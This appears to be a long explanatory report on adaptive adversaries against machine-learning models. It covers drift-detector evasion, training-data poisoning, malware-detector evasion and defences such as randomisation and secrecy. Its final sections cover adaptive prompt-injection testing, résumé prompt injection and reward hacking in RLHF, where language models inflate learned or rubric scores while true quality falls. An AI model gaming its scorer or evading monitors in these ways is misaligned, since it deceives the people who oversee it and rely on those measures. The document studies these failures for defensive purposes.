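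Most models always give the same prediction for the same features, which makes it hard to separate the prediction's effect on the outcome from the features' effect. In an invented example, x is a borrower's debts, ŷ is the bank's prediction of risk, and y is the borrower's eventual risk of default, all on suitable scales. The true relationship is y = x + 0.5ŷ, and the bank's model predicts ŷ = 2x, so all the records show y = 2x. An engineer could conclude that only debts matter, or that only the prediction matters, since y = ŷ fits just as well. If the bank switches to a model that predicts ŷ = x, the true risk will be 1.5x, but the first explanation forecasts 2x and the second forecasts x. The engineer couldn't have detected either error from the old records.

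Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which an engineer can use the records to separate the two effects. In the first, the predictions contain some randomness, so borrowers with the same debts get different predictions and the engineer can compare their outcomes.

The second case is an overparameterised model, one more complicated than the direct relation between features and outcome. If the bank had predicted ŷ = x² + x, the records would show y = 1.5x + 0.5x². An engineer who knows that debts affect default linearly can attribute the x² term to the prediction. This gives the correct effect of 0.5, but the answer will be wrong if the direct relation is also nonlinear.

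The third is when predictions take only a few values, such as "low risk" and "high risk". Borrowers just above and just below the cutoff are nearly identical, so a jump in defaults at the cutoff is probably an effect of the prediction. This comparison can fail if borrowers know the cutoff and adjust their records to get the better prediction. Estimating the effect far from the cutoff also requires assuming that the prediction and the features affect defaults separately.

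They tested these conditions on census data with simulated effects. When the features fully determined the predictions and none of the conditions held, including the logged predictions made forecasts about a new model worse. Under each of the three conditions, including them made the forecasts as good as those of a model trained on data from the new model, and even a little randomness in the predictions was enough to achieve this.

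None of this works if the company recorded only features and outcomes. An engineer who still has the old model might be able to reconstruct its predictions, but not random changes that nobody saved. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) recommends that services that choose content partly at random also log an item they could have shown instead and the relative probability of showing each. Many services could do this without collecting more data from their users.

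### Attackers who avoid the drift detector

An attacker may respond to the monitoring as well as to the model. Many drift detectors compare the items in two windows of time and raise an alarm if they differ. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) identifies the changes that such detectors cannot detect. For example, a detector that compares the latest 100 items with the 100 before them will miss any pattern that repeats every 100 items, however much the data change within each cycle, because both windows always contain the same mix.

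In Hinder and colleagues' experiments with artificial data, a detector of this kind found no significant change in such a stream, but one that compared recent items with a fixed set of the first 150 found the change easily. They therefore suggest combining detectors with different windows, because a stream would have to escape all of them to go unnoticed. They also recommend detectors that look for any change within a single window, which the trick can't defeat. The trick works only if the repeating pattern is present from the start, and an attacker who begins a new campaign usually changes the overall mix at that moment.

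Neither remedy stops an attacker who makes the change very small or very slow, as in the "boiling frog" attack on network monitoring. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) studies a standard detector that adds up evidence of a change until the total reaches an alarm level. A defender who wants fewer false alarms has to raise that level. An attacker who knows the level can then choose a change closer to normal traffic, although a smaller change may also achieve less.

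Having to fool both the classifier and the drift detector can make an attacker's task harder. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, assumed that analysts inspect the 500 programs that look least like the training data. Larger alterations generally got more malware past the classifier, but very large ones could lower the attacker's overall success when the detector was CADE. CADE measures how far a program is from a typical member of each class, and the heavily altered programs no longer resembled normal software.

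Another detector, Transcendent, gave less protection against large alterations. It measures distance from the boundary between malware and harmless software, so a very unusual program can look clearly harmless if it lies far enough on the harmless side. A defender therefore has to test the classifier and the detector as one system. Attackers may do the same, and *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (2026) studies alterations designed to fool a classifier while causing little measurable drift.

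### Testing on later data and simulated people

Before release, an engineer can test a model on data newer than its training data, as malware researchers do. The people who produced those data had never faced the new model, so the test covers only ordinary drift and responses to other models.

In a three-year malware test, *REPLICANT* (2026) found that a detector's accuracy on later programs was a poor guide to its resistance to attack. Regularly retraining a detector on newly labelled programs gave the best accuracy over time, with a score of 49.8, but attackers who knew the model succeeded 98.2% of the time. Training on simulated attacks reduced their success to 0.1%, but the detector scored only 29.5 on later programs. An engineer who tested only accuracy over time, or only resistance to attack, could therefore pick a detector that failed the other test.

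The engineer can test for new responses by simulating people who react to the candidate model, but she has to assume how much it costs them to make each change. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) proves that choosing a model based on a single assumed cost can greatly reduce accuracy if the true cost is different. It recommends choosing a model that does well under every cost she considers plausible.

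In the example of the school that admits children by the number of books at home, a requirement of 150 books classifies every family correctly if each added book costs 0.04. If the true cost is 0.03, unqualified families with more than 83 books get in. Each book between 83 and 100 accounts for 0.5% of all families, so the error is about 8%. At 0.05, the school rejects qualified families with up to 110 books, and the error is 5%. A school that knows only that the cost lies between 0.03 and 0.05 could require 153 books. The error would then be about 6.8% at a cost of 0.03, 6.5% at 0.05 and lower in between. At 0.04, it would be 1.5%, whereas a requirement of 150 books would produce no errors.

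The cost of gaming a classifier may also change after its release. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models how measures to prevent gaming affect the cost of later gaming. For instance, phishers who have paid for proxies can reuse them against the next filter. A simulation with fixed costs would miss this.

### Frozen and adaptive attacks

The last kind of test lets attackers study the finished system, including its defences, and change their methods. Researchers began to insist on this after a series of failures with image classifiers. As *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) recounts, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed in 2018 that a family of published defences had seemed strong only because the tests were faulty. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues required testers to adapt the attack to each defence, and other researchers introduced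 standard sets of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that variants of simple, known attacks still regularly break defences published at leading conferences.

The same problem appears in research on privacy. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) tested defences against attackers who try to infer whether particular data was used to train a system. It scored the attacks on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An attacker who ignored one of the defences scored 0.548, but an attacker who adapted to it scored 0.694. At realistic scale, none of the defences reduced adaptive attacks to guessing.

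For safeguards on language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that adaptive tests fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that the highest attack success rate on one model, averaged across defences, was 21.7% in frozen tests and 41.8% in adaptive tests. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a frozen test measures resistance to known attacks, but people mistakenly treat the result as evidence of resistance to attackers.

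An adaptive test can still make a defence look stronger than it is. The testers may not look hard enough, so their failure to break a defence doesn't prove that nobody can. *0%, 45%, or 99%* adds that a test may give the defence information it would not have in real use, and a stronger attack won't reveal that error. But testers often know more about the system than real attackers do, at least at first, so their success rate doesn't predict what will happen in the first week of use.

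The results also apply only to the version the testers studied. Once the engineer fixes the weaknesses they found, the same attacks are a frozen set, and the testers need to start again with the new version.

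## Which defences still help once opponents adapt?

Few defences stop an adapting opponent permanently. Most work by making each new way around them require money or time, or weaken the attack, and they last as long as the opponent is unwilling to accept those drawbacks. Some also burden honest people or give attackers something new to target.

### Retraining faster

Engineers usually respond to a new attack by retraining the model sooner. Suppose spammers need three days after each update to find a way past the filter, and each update blocks the one they were using. If the filter is updated every 30 days, they have a way past it for 27 of them, or 90% of the time. Weekly updates cut this to 57%, and updates every three days cut it to zero. If each update takes 5,000 newly labelled messages at 10 cents each, the monthly labelling bill rises from $500 to about $2,100 and then to $5,000.

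This calculation overstates the benefit of retraining, because an update can break a disguise only after somebody has labelled examples of it. If labels take two days to arrive, every disguise works for at least two days, however often the engineer retrains. Li and Vorobeychik call repeated relearning a weak solution, partly because it needs new labels. They add that crowdsourcing the labels gives attackers a chance to mislabel the data.

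Up-to-date training data also do little against an attacker who studies the new model, as the malware test in *REPLICANT* found.

### When attackers write the training data

A filter that retrains on its own incoming mail learns partly from messages that spammers wrote. Huang and colleagues describe a dictionary attack that exploits this in SpamBayes, a free filter that scores each word by how often it has occurred in spam and in legitimate mail. The spammer sends messages containing a huge list of ordinary words. The recipient correctly labels them as spam, the filter retrains, and every word on the list now counts as a sign of spam. The filter then starts sending legitimate mail to the spam folder, so the owner is likely to switch it off and see all the spam.

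The attack works mainly through rare words. Suppose a simple word-counting filter has been trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a word has appeared in three of the legitimate messages and none of the spam. After 100 attack messages, that word is about 33 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. A word that was in 2,000 messages of each kind hardly changes. Most legitimate messages contain several rare words, even though any particular one is unlikely to appear in the next message.

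In a focused attack, the spammer guesses the words of a particular message and sends spam that contains them, so that the filter blocks the real message when it arrives. A dishonest business could use this to keep a competitor from receiving orders. *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Barreno, 2008) reports that a dictionary attack made the filter unusable when the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, and that focused attacks kept victims from receiving the targeted messages 90% of the time.

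The defender can screen the training data. For each new message, the method that Huang and colleagues describe trains one filter with the message and one without it, compares the two on a test set of messages with known labels, and discards the new message if it causes many extra errors. This method rejected every dictionary attack, but also some useful mail. With a training set of 1,000 messages, screening reduced the share of legitimate mail classified correctly from 98% to 95% and raised the share of spam classified correctly from 80% to 87%. The filter's owner would therefore lose more than twice as much legitimate mail. A focused attack should be harder to screen out, since it is meant to make the filter misclassify one future message that probably resembles nothing in the test set.

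Network monitoring has the same weakness. One detector missed 3.67% of denial-of-service attacks when its training data were clean, but 28% after an attacker had increased traffic on the network's links by an average of 10%. As a remedy, Huang and colleagues replaced the variance, which a few extreme values can inflate, with a measure of spread based on medians.

Keeping old data also makes a model harder to manipulate. For one type of anomaly detector that never discards data, the number of points an attacker must plant grows exponentially with the distance the attacker wants to move the model. But keeping everything also makes the detector slow to follow legitimate changes in the data. Retraining quickly on recent data reduces this lag but gives up some of the protection against planted points.

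### Can a defender afford to wait for attacks?

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) challenges the common view among security managers that it is better to look for weaknesses in advance than to respond to attacks. It uses a game in which a defender divides a fixed budget among the routes into a system. Spending on a route raises the attacker's cost of using it. The attacker sees the defender's allocation and then picks a route.

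The reactive defender knows only the routes that attackers have already used, and after each attack it moves some of its budget to the route the attacker took. Suppose an online marketplace knows of three routes that are equally hard to defend: stolen cards, fake listings and hijacked accounts. It divides its budget in proportion to each route's weight, starting with equal weights, and doubles a route's weight after each attack through it. Two attacks with stolen cards raise that route's share from a third to 67%. If the attackers then switch to fake listings, the shares become 57% for cards, 29% for listings and 14% for accounts. A defender who moved the whole budget to the latest route would leave the other two unguarded, so attackers could keep switching to an unguarded route.

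Barth and colleagues measured the attacker's total reward divided by the total cost of the attacks. They proved that, given enough rounds, a reactive defender can keep this return from exceeding what the attacker would get against the best fixed plan by more than a chosen percentage, however small. The fixed planner knows the whole system from the start. The reactive defender doesn't need to know the attackers' aims and spends nothing on defending against attacks that never come.

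The theorem holds only if no single attack can be ruinous, the defender notices attacks and can move money and staff freely, and each extra dollar spent on a route raises the attacker's cost by the same amount. A company that loses some money to card fraud each week may come close to meeting these conditions, but a hospital that one malicious attachment could shut down fails the first. The spending condition suits a manager's budget better than a single filter, because a given disguise either passes a filter or fails. The theorem compares a reactive defender with a plan that never changes, so it leaves open how that defender would compare with a planner who revises the plan often. Still, it gives a reason to learn from the whole record of attacks rather than only the latest one. Learning only from the latest attack was also the trouble with the simulated spam filter that kept cycling.

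### Features an attack can't do without

An engineer who doesn't want to wait can train on simulated attacks. Li and Vorobeychik set out a general version:

1. Train a classifier on the original data.
2. For each malicious example, compute the altered version that an attacker would use against this classifier.
3. Add the altered versions to the training data and retrain.
4. Repeat until the simulated attacker produces nothing new.

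In their experiments this took between 5 and 20 rounds. When the process stops, the training data contain every disguise the simulated attacker would use against the final classifier. A low error on the training data therefore guarantees a low error against that attacker, but not necessarily against one who can make changes that the simulation leaves out.

Simulations usually change the numerical features directly, which can produce attacks that nobody could carry out. For example, adding an object to a PDF makes the file larger, but a simulated attacker can add the object and shrink the file. The simulated attacker may also delete the script that does the damage. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) tests whether training on simulated attacks protects against real ones. Its main real attack, EvadeML,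 repeatedly inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a malicious PDF, runs the result in a sealed test environment to check that it still does harm, and keeps the versions that the detector rates least malicious.

They then looked for features that an attacker cannot change without breaking the attack, which they call conserved features. One detector, SL2013, uses 6,087 features, of which only 8 were conserved. A statistician would pick different features, such as whether the file names an author. That feature can separate malicious files from harmless ones very well, but only because attackers don't bother to add an author's name, which they can do as soon as they need to. In the last column of the table, the simulated attacker may change anything except the conserved features. The figures give the share of 100 malicious files that EvadeML failed to get past the detector.

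| Detector | Ordinary training | Trained on EvadeML itself | Trained on simulated attacks | Simulated attacks that keep conserved features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (file structure) | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost (file structure) | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate (file content) | 2% | 96% | 100% | not applicable |

Tong and colleagues also tested the detectors on MalGAN, an attack that uses neural networks to add harmless-looking features. Most of the detectors trained on EvadeML caught none of the altered files, while those trained with conserved features caught them all. Training on EvadeML, which an engineer might choose from the table alone, had taught the detectors to recognise that one attack. It therefore has the same problem as a frozen attack set, and takes more work.

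A detector that uses only the conserved features isn't a good alternative. It withstood EvadeML completely, but it missed 11% of unaltered malware when its threshold was set to flag 4% of harmless files. An attacker can also hide a conserved feature without removing it. Tong and colleagues did this by writing names such as "JavaScript" in a numerical code that PDF readers can decode but one detector's software could not. A version of that detector that used only conserved features then missed every file. The version that used all its features, and had trained on simulated attacks that left the conserved ones unchanged, still caught 98%.

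These results come from one file format, and the definition of conserved features covers only those with yes-or-no values. The idea should carry over to spam, where Tong and colleagues suggest links and attachments as candidates, for the same reason that the advertisers in the invented example at the start kept their links to the shop. A defence of this kind can also succeed by making an attack harder without preventing it. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that attackers needed up to 21 times as many basic changes to a file to get past the paper's robust model as to get past the comparison models.

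### Tossing a coin

Suppose a mail provider has two detectors and a phisher has two disguises. Detector A catches only the first disguise and detector B only the second. If the provider always uses the same detector, the phisher learns which one and uses the disguise it misses, so every message gets through. If the provider tosses a fair coin for each message, the phisher cannot know which detector will check it, and the provider catches half the messages whichever disguise the phisher uses. A biased coin catches fewer. If the provider uses A 70% of the time, the phisher picks the second disguise and the provider catches only 30%.

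The provider could instead run both detectors on every message and catch everything. Tossing a coin to choose one detector makes sense only if running both would block too much legitimate mail. If each detector wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate mail, and they block different messages, running both blocks 2% and tossing a coin blocks 1%. Tossing a coin also does little to stop a spammer who can send twice as many messages, because as many get through as before. A phisher targeting one person is less able to try again, because a second odd message may alert the victim.

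Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, similarly found that the best defence depends on whether attacks are targeted or indiscriminate. The defender should choose between two classifiers with equal probability if attacks are targeted, even when one classifier is more accurate, but should usually use only the more accurate one if attacks are indiscriminate.

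How much the coin helps against a targeted attack depends on how different the classifiers are. In their model, an attack built to beat one classifier also beats the other with probability 1 − Δ, where Δ is the share of items on which the two disagree. With a fair coin, the attack succeeds with probability

½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − Δ) = 1 − Δ/2

Two classifiers that are each wrong on 3% of items can disagree on at most 6%, so the attack still succeeds at least 97% of the time. Better classifiers are more alike, so randomising between them helps less. In Vorobeychik and Li's experiments with email, choosing at random between two filters made them harder for an attacker to copy, but the advantage shrank with more training data. The formula may understate the benefit of randomising in some cases, because it assumes that the classifiers agree about disguised items as often as about ordinary ones. That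 assumption fails for the phisher's two disguises. An engineer who wants to randomise should therefore look for detectors that fail on different disguises, and measure this on disguised items.

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, randomise the threshold instead of the detector. In their game, attackers choose how hard to attack. They keep their gains even if detected, but then pay a fixed penalty. Suppose a fraudster with a stolen shopping account can spend any multiple of $10 and loses $100 if the account is shut down. If the limit is fixed at $50, the fraudster can safely spend $40. If the shop instead draws its limit at random so that each additional $10 raises the chance of detection by 10 percentage points, each step gains the fraudster $10 and adds $10 to the expected loss. The fraudster can then no longer choose a safe amount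 just below the limit. In general, the defender sets the probability of each threshold to the attacker's extra gain at that step divided by the penalty for detection.

Dritsoula and colleagues point out that their assumption about rewards fits a malicious app, which earns money until the store removes it, but not a spam message that the filter blocks before anyone reads it. Another drawback of random limits is that two honest customers who behave identically can get different answers, and a bank would find that hard to defend to the one it refused.

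### Does secrecy help?

Keeping a classifier secret looks like a free defence. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, showed that it can raise the error instead. People who don't know the rule f form some estimate of it, f̂, for example by comparing results with friends, and change their features to satisfy the estimate. The price of opacity is

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

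where the first term is the classifier's error when people respond to their estimate and the second is its error when they respond to the real rule. If the price is positive, the institution would do better to publish.

In the example of the school that counts books, a small misunderstanding causes many errors. When each added book cost 0.04, a published requirement of 150 classified every family correctly. Suppose the school instead keeps this requirement secret and families believe it is 140. Their estimate is nearly right, since only 5% of all families own between 140 and 150 books. But every qualified family with between 100 and 140 books now buys just enough to reach 140, so the school rejects them along with that 5%. In total, it wrongly rejects 25% of all families. If families had believed the requirement was 160, the error would have been 5%, from qualified families who thought it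 was out of reach.

Ghalme and colleagues call the larger group the enlargement set, and proved that everyone in it is rejected when the rule is secret but would have been accepted if it were published. In their experiments with loan applications, secrecy disproportionately harmed applicants with few social connections, who had fewer results to learn from. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes a related result, that groups can receive unfair outcomes when people see only the scores of others like themselves.

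Keeping a rule secret can also reduce error. If the school had set its requirement at 100 without considering gaming, publishing it would have produced an error of 25%, and keeping it secret from everyone would have produced none. In the Kenyan phone experiment, both rules also did better when hidden than when published, though participants had only a week to work out the formula.

Secrecy is safer when the only people who respond to the classifier are ones it should reject. Anyone who gets through on a wrong guess about the rule could also have got through by knowing it, so hiding the rule can't raise the error. The added error from secrecy is therefore much more of a problem for banks and schools than for spam filters.

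A secret defence may not stay secret. Vorobeychik and Li proved that if a defender can efficiently learn a classifier from examples, an attacker who sees enough of its decisions can efficiently learn to copy it. Ghalme and colleagues mention a German project that collected credit reports from volunteers to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company. Dritsoula and colleagues calculated how much a second, secret feature would help a network administrator who already counts visits to a valuable server. The feature, the proportion of a user's connections that fail, helped a great deal while attackers were unaware of it. After they found out and adjusted, most of the gain disappeared, though the administrator was still better off than with the first feature alone.

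An institution can also publish part of a rule, which gives people the kind of partial knowledge that *Bayesian Strategic Classification* considers. The parts worth publishing are those that honest people can meet more easily than attackers can. Suppose the marketplace blocks listings with no photograph of the actual item, and listings from sellers who share a bank account with someone it has banned. If it explains neither check, honest sellers who forgot the photograph stay blocked. If it explains both, fraudsters open new bank accounts. If it explains only the photograph check, honest sellers add a photograph, which is harder for people with nothing to sell, and the bank account check keeps working until fraudsters figure it out.

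### Slower and vaguer answers

Attackers can learn an unknown rule by testing inputs and seeing the results, so a defender can slow them down by delaying the results. If a fraud threshold lies somewhere between 0 and 10, an attacker can find it to within 0.01 by testing the midpoint of the remaining range ten times. With instant results, this takes seconds. If a marketplace reviews listings once a day and announces the results together, the search takes ten days, and the threshold may have changed by then. But an attacker with a thousand accounts can test a thousand values at once and find the threshold after a single day, so delay helps only to the extent that the defender limits new accounts.

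A detector that gives less detailed answers gives attackers less guidance. EvadeML uses the detector's score to judge which altered file to develop further, and would have much less guidance if it learned only whether the file was blocked. However, Lowd and Meek's spammer succeeded with only yes-or-no answers, but needed thousands of test messages. Huang and colleagues suggest that a defender might recognise such tests and answer them misleadingly, although in 2011 they knew of no proven defence against evasion of any kind.

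These measures also hurt honest users. A seller whose listing was blocked over a mistyped address has to wait a day to find out and then guess why. An applicant who would pay off a debt to qualify for a loan can't know that the debt was the problem. Misleading answers are worse, because the defender will sometimes give them to honest users by mistake. A defender can limit the harm by answering established customers quickly and in detail while making new accounts wait, but this gives attackers more reason to hijack established accounts.

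### Fees, identity checks and penalties

Some defences make attacks more expensive without classifying anything. Li and Vorobeychik mention a 2006 model by Eran Reshef and Eilon Solan of how spammers respond to three measures: higher email fees, filtering and a register of people who want no spam. Fees and filters reinforce each other. If a spammer earns $50 for every million messages delivered and has no other costs, a fee of just over 0.005 cents per message sent makes the business unprofitable without a filter. With a filter that stops 90% of spam, a tenth of that fee is enough. Someone who sends 30 messages a day would pay about 55 cents a year at the higher fee and about 5 cents at the lower one. However, spam often comes from hijacked computers, whose owners would receive the bill.

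Identity checks make losing an account a bigger setback, because the attacker can't open another in a minute. They also let the classifier be less strict. In the example of the stolen shopping account, if detection cost the fraudster $200 instead of $100, the shop would need to raise the chance of detection by only 5 percentage points for each extra $10, and so would stop fewer honest customers. However, some honest people lack the right documents, and criminals can buy stolen ones. Tests that ask users to prove they are human have a similar loophole, which Koobface exploited by making its victims solve the puzzles.

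A legal penalty deters an attacker in proportion to its size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A $10,000 fine that reaches one spammer in 10,000 adds a dollar to each spammer's expected costs. Fines are a greater threat to a loan applicant who signs a false statement under a real name. Barth and colleagues expect attackers whose returns fall far enough to look for other work or attack somebody else. One provider's success may therefore come partly from attackers moving to other providers, which its own figures will not show.

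### Matching the defence to the responder

Most of these methods assume an opponent who gains when the defender loses. They are poorly suited to people who react to a model without working against it. A driver who avoids a forecast traffic jam, for example, has nothing to hide, and no penalty or secret threshold would make the forecast more accurate. In the table, "spear phishing" means sending a deceptive message written for one particular person.

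| Who responds | Defences that suit them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk attackers, such as spammers | Frequent retraining on screened data; features their business depends on; a cost for each message or account | Labels arrive late, and attackers write part of the training data |
| Targeted attackers, such as spear phishers | Training on realistic simulated attacks; a random choice between detectors with different blind spots; slow or vague answers | One success may be enough, so learning from past attacks can come too late |
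| Applicants who want a favourable decision | A published rule that allows for their response and rewards real improvement; penalties for false statements | Qualified people may have to spend money to prove it |
| Users with no wish to deceive, such as drivers | Forecasts that take account of their own effect | Someone has to measure that effect first |

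## What changes when AI systems do the adapting?

AI systems can take part in adaptation in two ways. First, spammers, applicants and fraudsters can use language models to alter what they send. People still choose the aim, and the software makes the alterations easier. Second, engineers can train a model to produce whatever an automated scorer rates highly. The model's outputs then shift in response to the scorer, even if nobody wants to deceive anyone.

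### Cheaper rewriting

A language model that rewrites a letter in seconds lowers the cost in an applicant's best response and leaves the gain as it was.

Suppose a program scores application letters from 0 to 10 for how well they match a job advertisement. If no one gamed the program, scores would be spread evenly between 5 and 10 for qualified applicants and between 0 and 5 for unqualified applicants, with equal numbers in each group. Acceptance is worth 2, as in the school example. The table shows the employer's best pass mark as raising a letter's score gets easier.

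| Cost per point | Best pass mark | Applicants wrongly classified | Average cost for qualified applicants to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0% | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 0% | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 30% | 0.625 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 50% | 0.5 |

When the cost per point falls to 0.4, the employer stays accurate by raising the pass mark. The total cost to qualified applicants rises, even though each point costs less, because nearly all of them now have to rewrite their letters. After that, the employer cannot raise the mark any further. At 0.2, almost anyone can produce a perfect letter, so the employer can no longer learn anything about an applicant from the score. If only some applicants have the tool, no single pass mark works for both those who have it and those who don't, which is the problem Hu and colleagues found with unequal costs.

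When data are easier to change, repeated retraining is also less likely to converge. In the simplest spam game, halving the effort a change requires doubles how far senders move, and the convergence theorem applies only when responses to the model are weak.

These predictions assume that people work out their best response. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, point out that people may instead follow a language model's advice, and compare that advice with the responses the theory predicts. People who consult the same language model may make the same mistakes. The noisy-response model of Jagadeesan and colleagues would then fit badly, because it depends on mistakes averaging out.

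### Cover letters that no longer tell employers much

Freelancer.com, a site where workers apply for jobs in writing, gave some of its workers an AI cover-letter tool. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) compared how letters changed among workers with and without access, and found that those with access wrote letters that matched the job posts more closely. After the tool arrived, the correlation between a well-matched letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. The fall was larger among experienced employers, and it was immediate, so slow drift probably doesn't explain it. Employers turned to workers' job histories instead.

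This is good evidence that a signal loses value when it becomes easy to produce. The employers also did what Kantarcioglu and colleagues recommended for filters, and moved to a feature that is harder to change. But the study measured replies from employers, so it doesn't show that applicants were writing to suit automated screening. Employers already favoured well-matched letters, so the adaptation didn't begin with a new decision rule. Instead, the tool changed how strongly workers could respond to that preference, which means that the distribution map itself changed, in the notation used earlier.

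*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin, 2025) used data from the same site to estimate a model in which a good application takes effort and therefore reveals something about ability. In a simulated market where applications reveal nothing about ability, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The simulation is an extreme case, and these figures do not measure the effect of language models.

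Applicants can also add text to their résumés to influence the language model that ranks them. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) found in simulations that the rankings were most vulnerable when few candidates added such text and the candidates were similar in quality.

### More messages, or different messages?

Language models can increase the number of phishing attacks by making messages cheaper to write, even if no attacker adapts to the filter. Suppose a personalised phishing message takes $4 worth of a person's time to write and brings in 50 cents on average if it is delivered. Nobody would send it at that cost. If a language model writes it for 5 cents, it is worth sending even when a filter stops 80% of such messages, because it still brings in 10 cents on average. The filter's owner would then see many more machine-written phishing messages.

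A count of machine-written messages measures only their volume. To show adaptation to a filter, researchers would need to find that the messages changed after the filter changed, and that they changed differently where a different filter was in use.

If a university's detector of AI-written text catches fewer essays each term, students may be rewording their essays to escape it, or they may be using newer language models whose prose differs from the detector's training examples. As with malware detectors, the detection rate alone can't show which is happening.

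### Training against a learned scorer

Engineers often train language models by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high score more likely. A program can score an answer to a sum, but not a short story or a counsellor's reply. For such tasks the score often comes from a reward model, which is a model that has learned to predict people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the engineers fit the reward model r so that

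P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r(A) − r(B))</sup>)

If A scores one point more than B, for instance, the reward model puts the chance that a person prefers A at 73%.

The reward model is usually trained on comparisons between answers that the language model gave before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then moves the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, so the reward model has to score answers unlike those it was trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) interprets the resulting failure as a consequence of covariate shift. The mix of answers changes while the quality of any particular answer stays the same. The shift is endogenous, because a different reward model would have led to different answers.

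### How the score rises while quality falls

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) includes a small example of how a useful reward model can mislead. A language model gives one of three answers to a question. The reward model's score depends partly on the answer's quality and partly on an irrelevant feature that the third answer happens to have.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Reward-model score |
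|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad but overrated | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The scorer looks sound on ordinary outputs because it ranks the good answer above the mediocre one, and the bad one rarely appears. An engineer might then draw several answers and keep the highest-scoring one.

| Answers drawn | Share of bad answers kept | Average score | Average quality |
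|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.635 | 0.537 |

At first the selection mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones, and both columns rise. Once the mediocre answers are gone, the selection can raise the score further only by replacing good answers with overrated ones. Researchers call this over-optimisation, an instance of Goodhart's law.

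Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. It labelled the comparisons from which they trained smaller reward models, and it also supplied the measure of true quality. They measured how far the outputs had moved by the Kullback–Leibler divergence K, which is zero when the distribution of outputs has not changed. With d = √K, the gain in true quality followed

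d(a − b d) when they kept the best of several answers

d(a − b log d) when they used reinforcement learning

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. In the first formula, quality peaks at d = a/2b, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers per question, then checked it with up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, and so did less damage when pushed far.

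They attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the range of the training comparisons. If longer answers were always better within that range, a reward model may keep favouring length after extra length stops helping. But not every faulty scorer produces a rise and a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a scorer that rates every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer does no harm.

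### Results from 2026

The effect persists in recent models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model as a clinical counsellor, using a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences. The reward score kept rising, but the score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. In a similar run on short stories, the benchmark score fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8. Each peak is the best of many noisy measurements, so a small drop would appear even if quality had only levelled off. The outputs are stronger evidence. By the end, about 60% of the counsellor's replies began with "Okay", compared with almost none at the start, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever its subject.

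Some engineers replace the reward model with a rubric, a list of criteria that another language model checks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares a weak grader's decisions with those of a panel of three stronger models. Of the medical criteria that the weak grader marked as newly satisfied, the panel unanimously rejected 39% early in training and 65% later. On a separate health benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader improved until step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger grader, the panel rejected between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend, and the benchmark result was still improving when training ended.

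A better grader can't correct for what the checklist leaves out. Even with a stronger grader, judges who didn't use the checklist preferred the original model's answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same problem in medical advice after training a small model on checklists scored by adding up points. The model's score on that type of checklist rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on doctor-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case.

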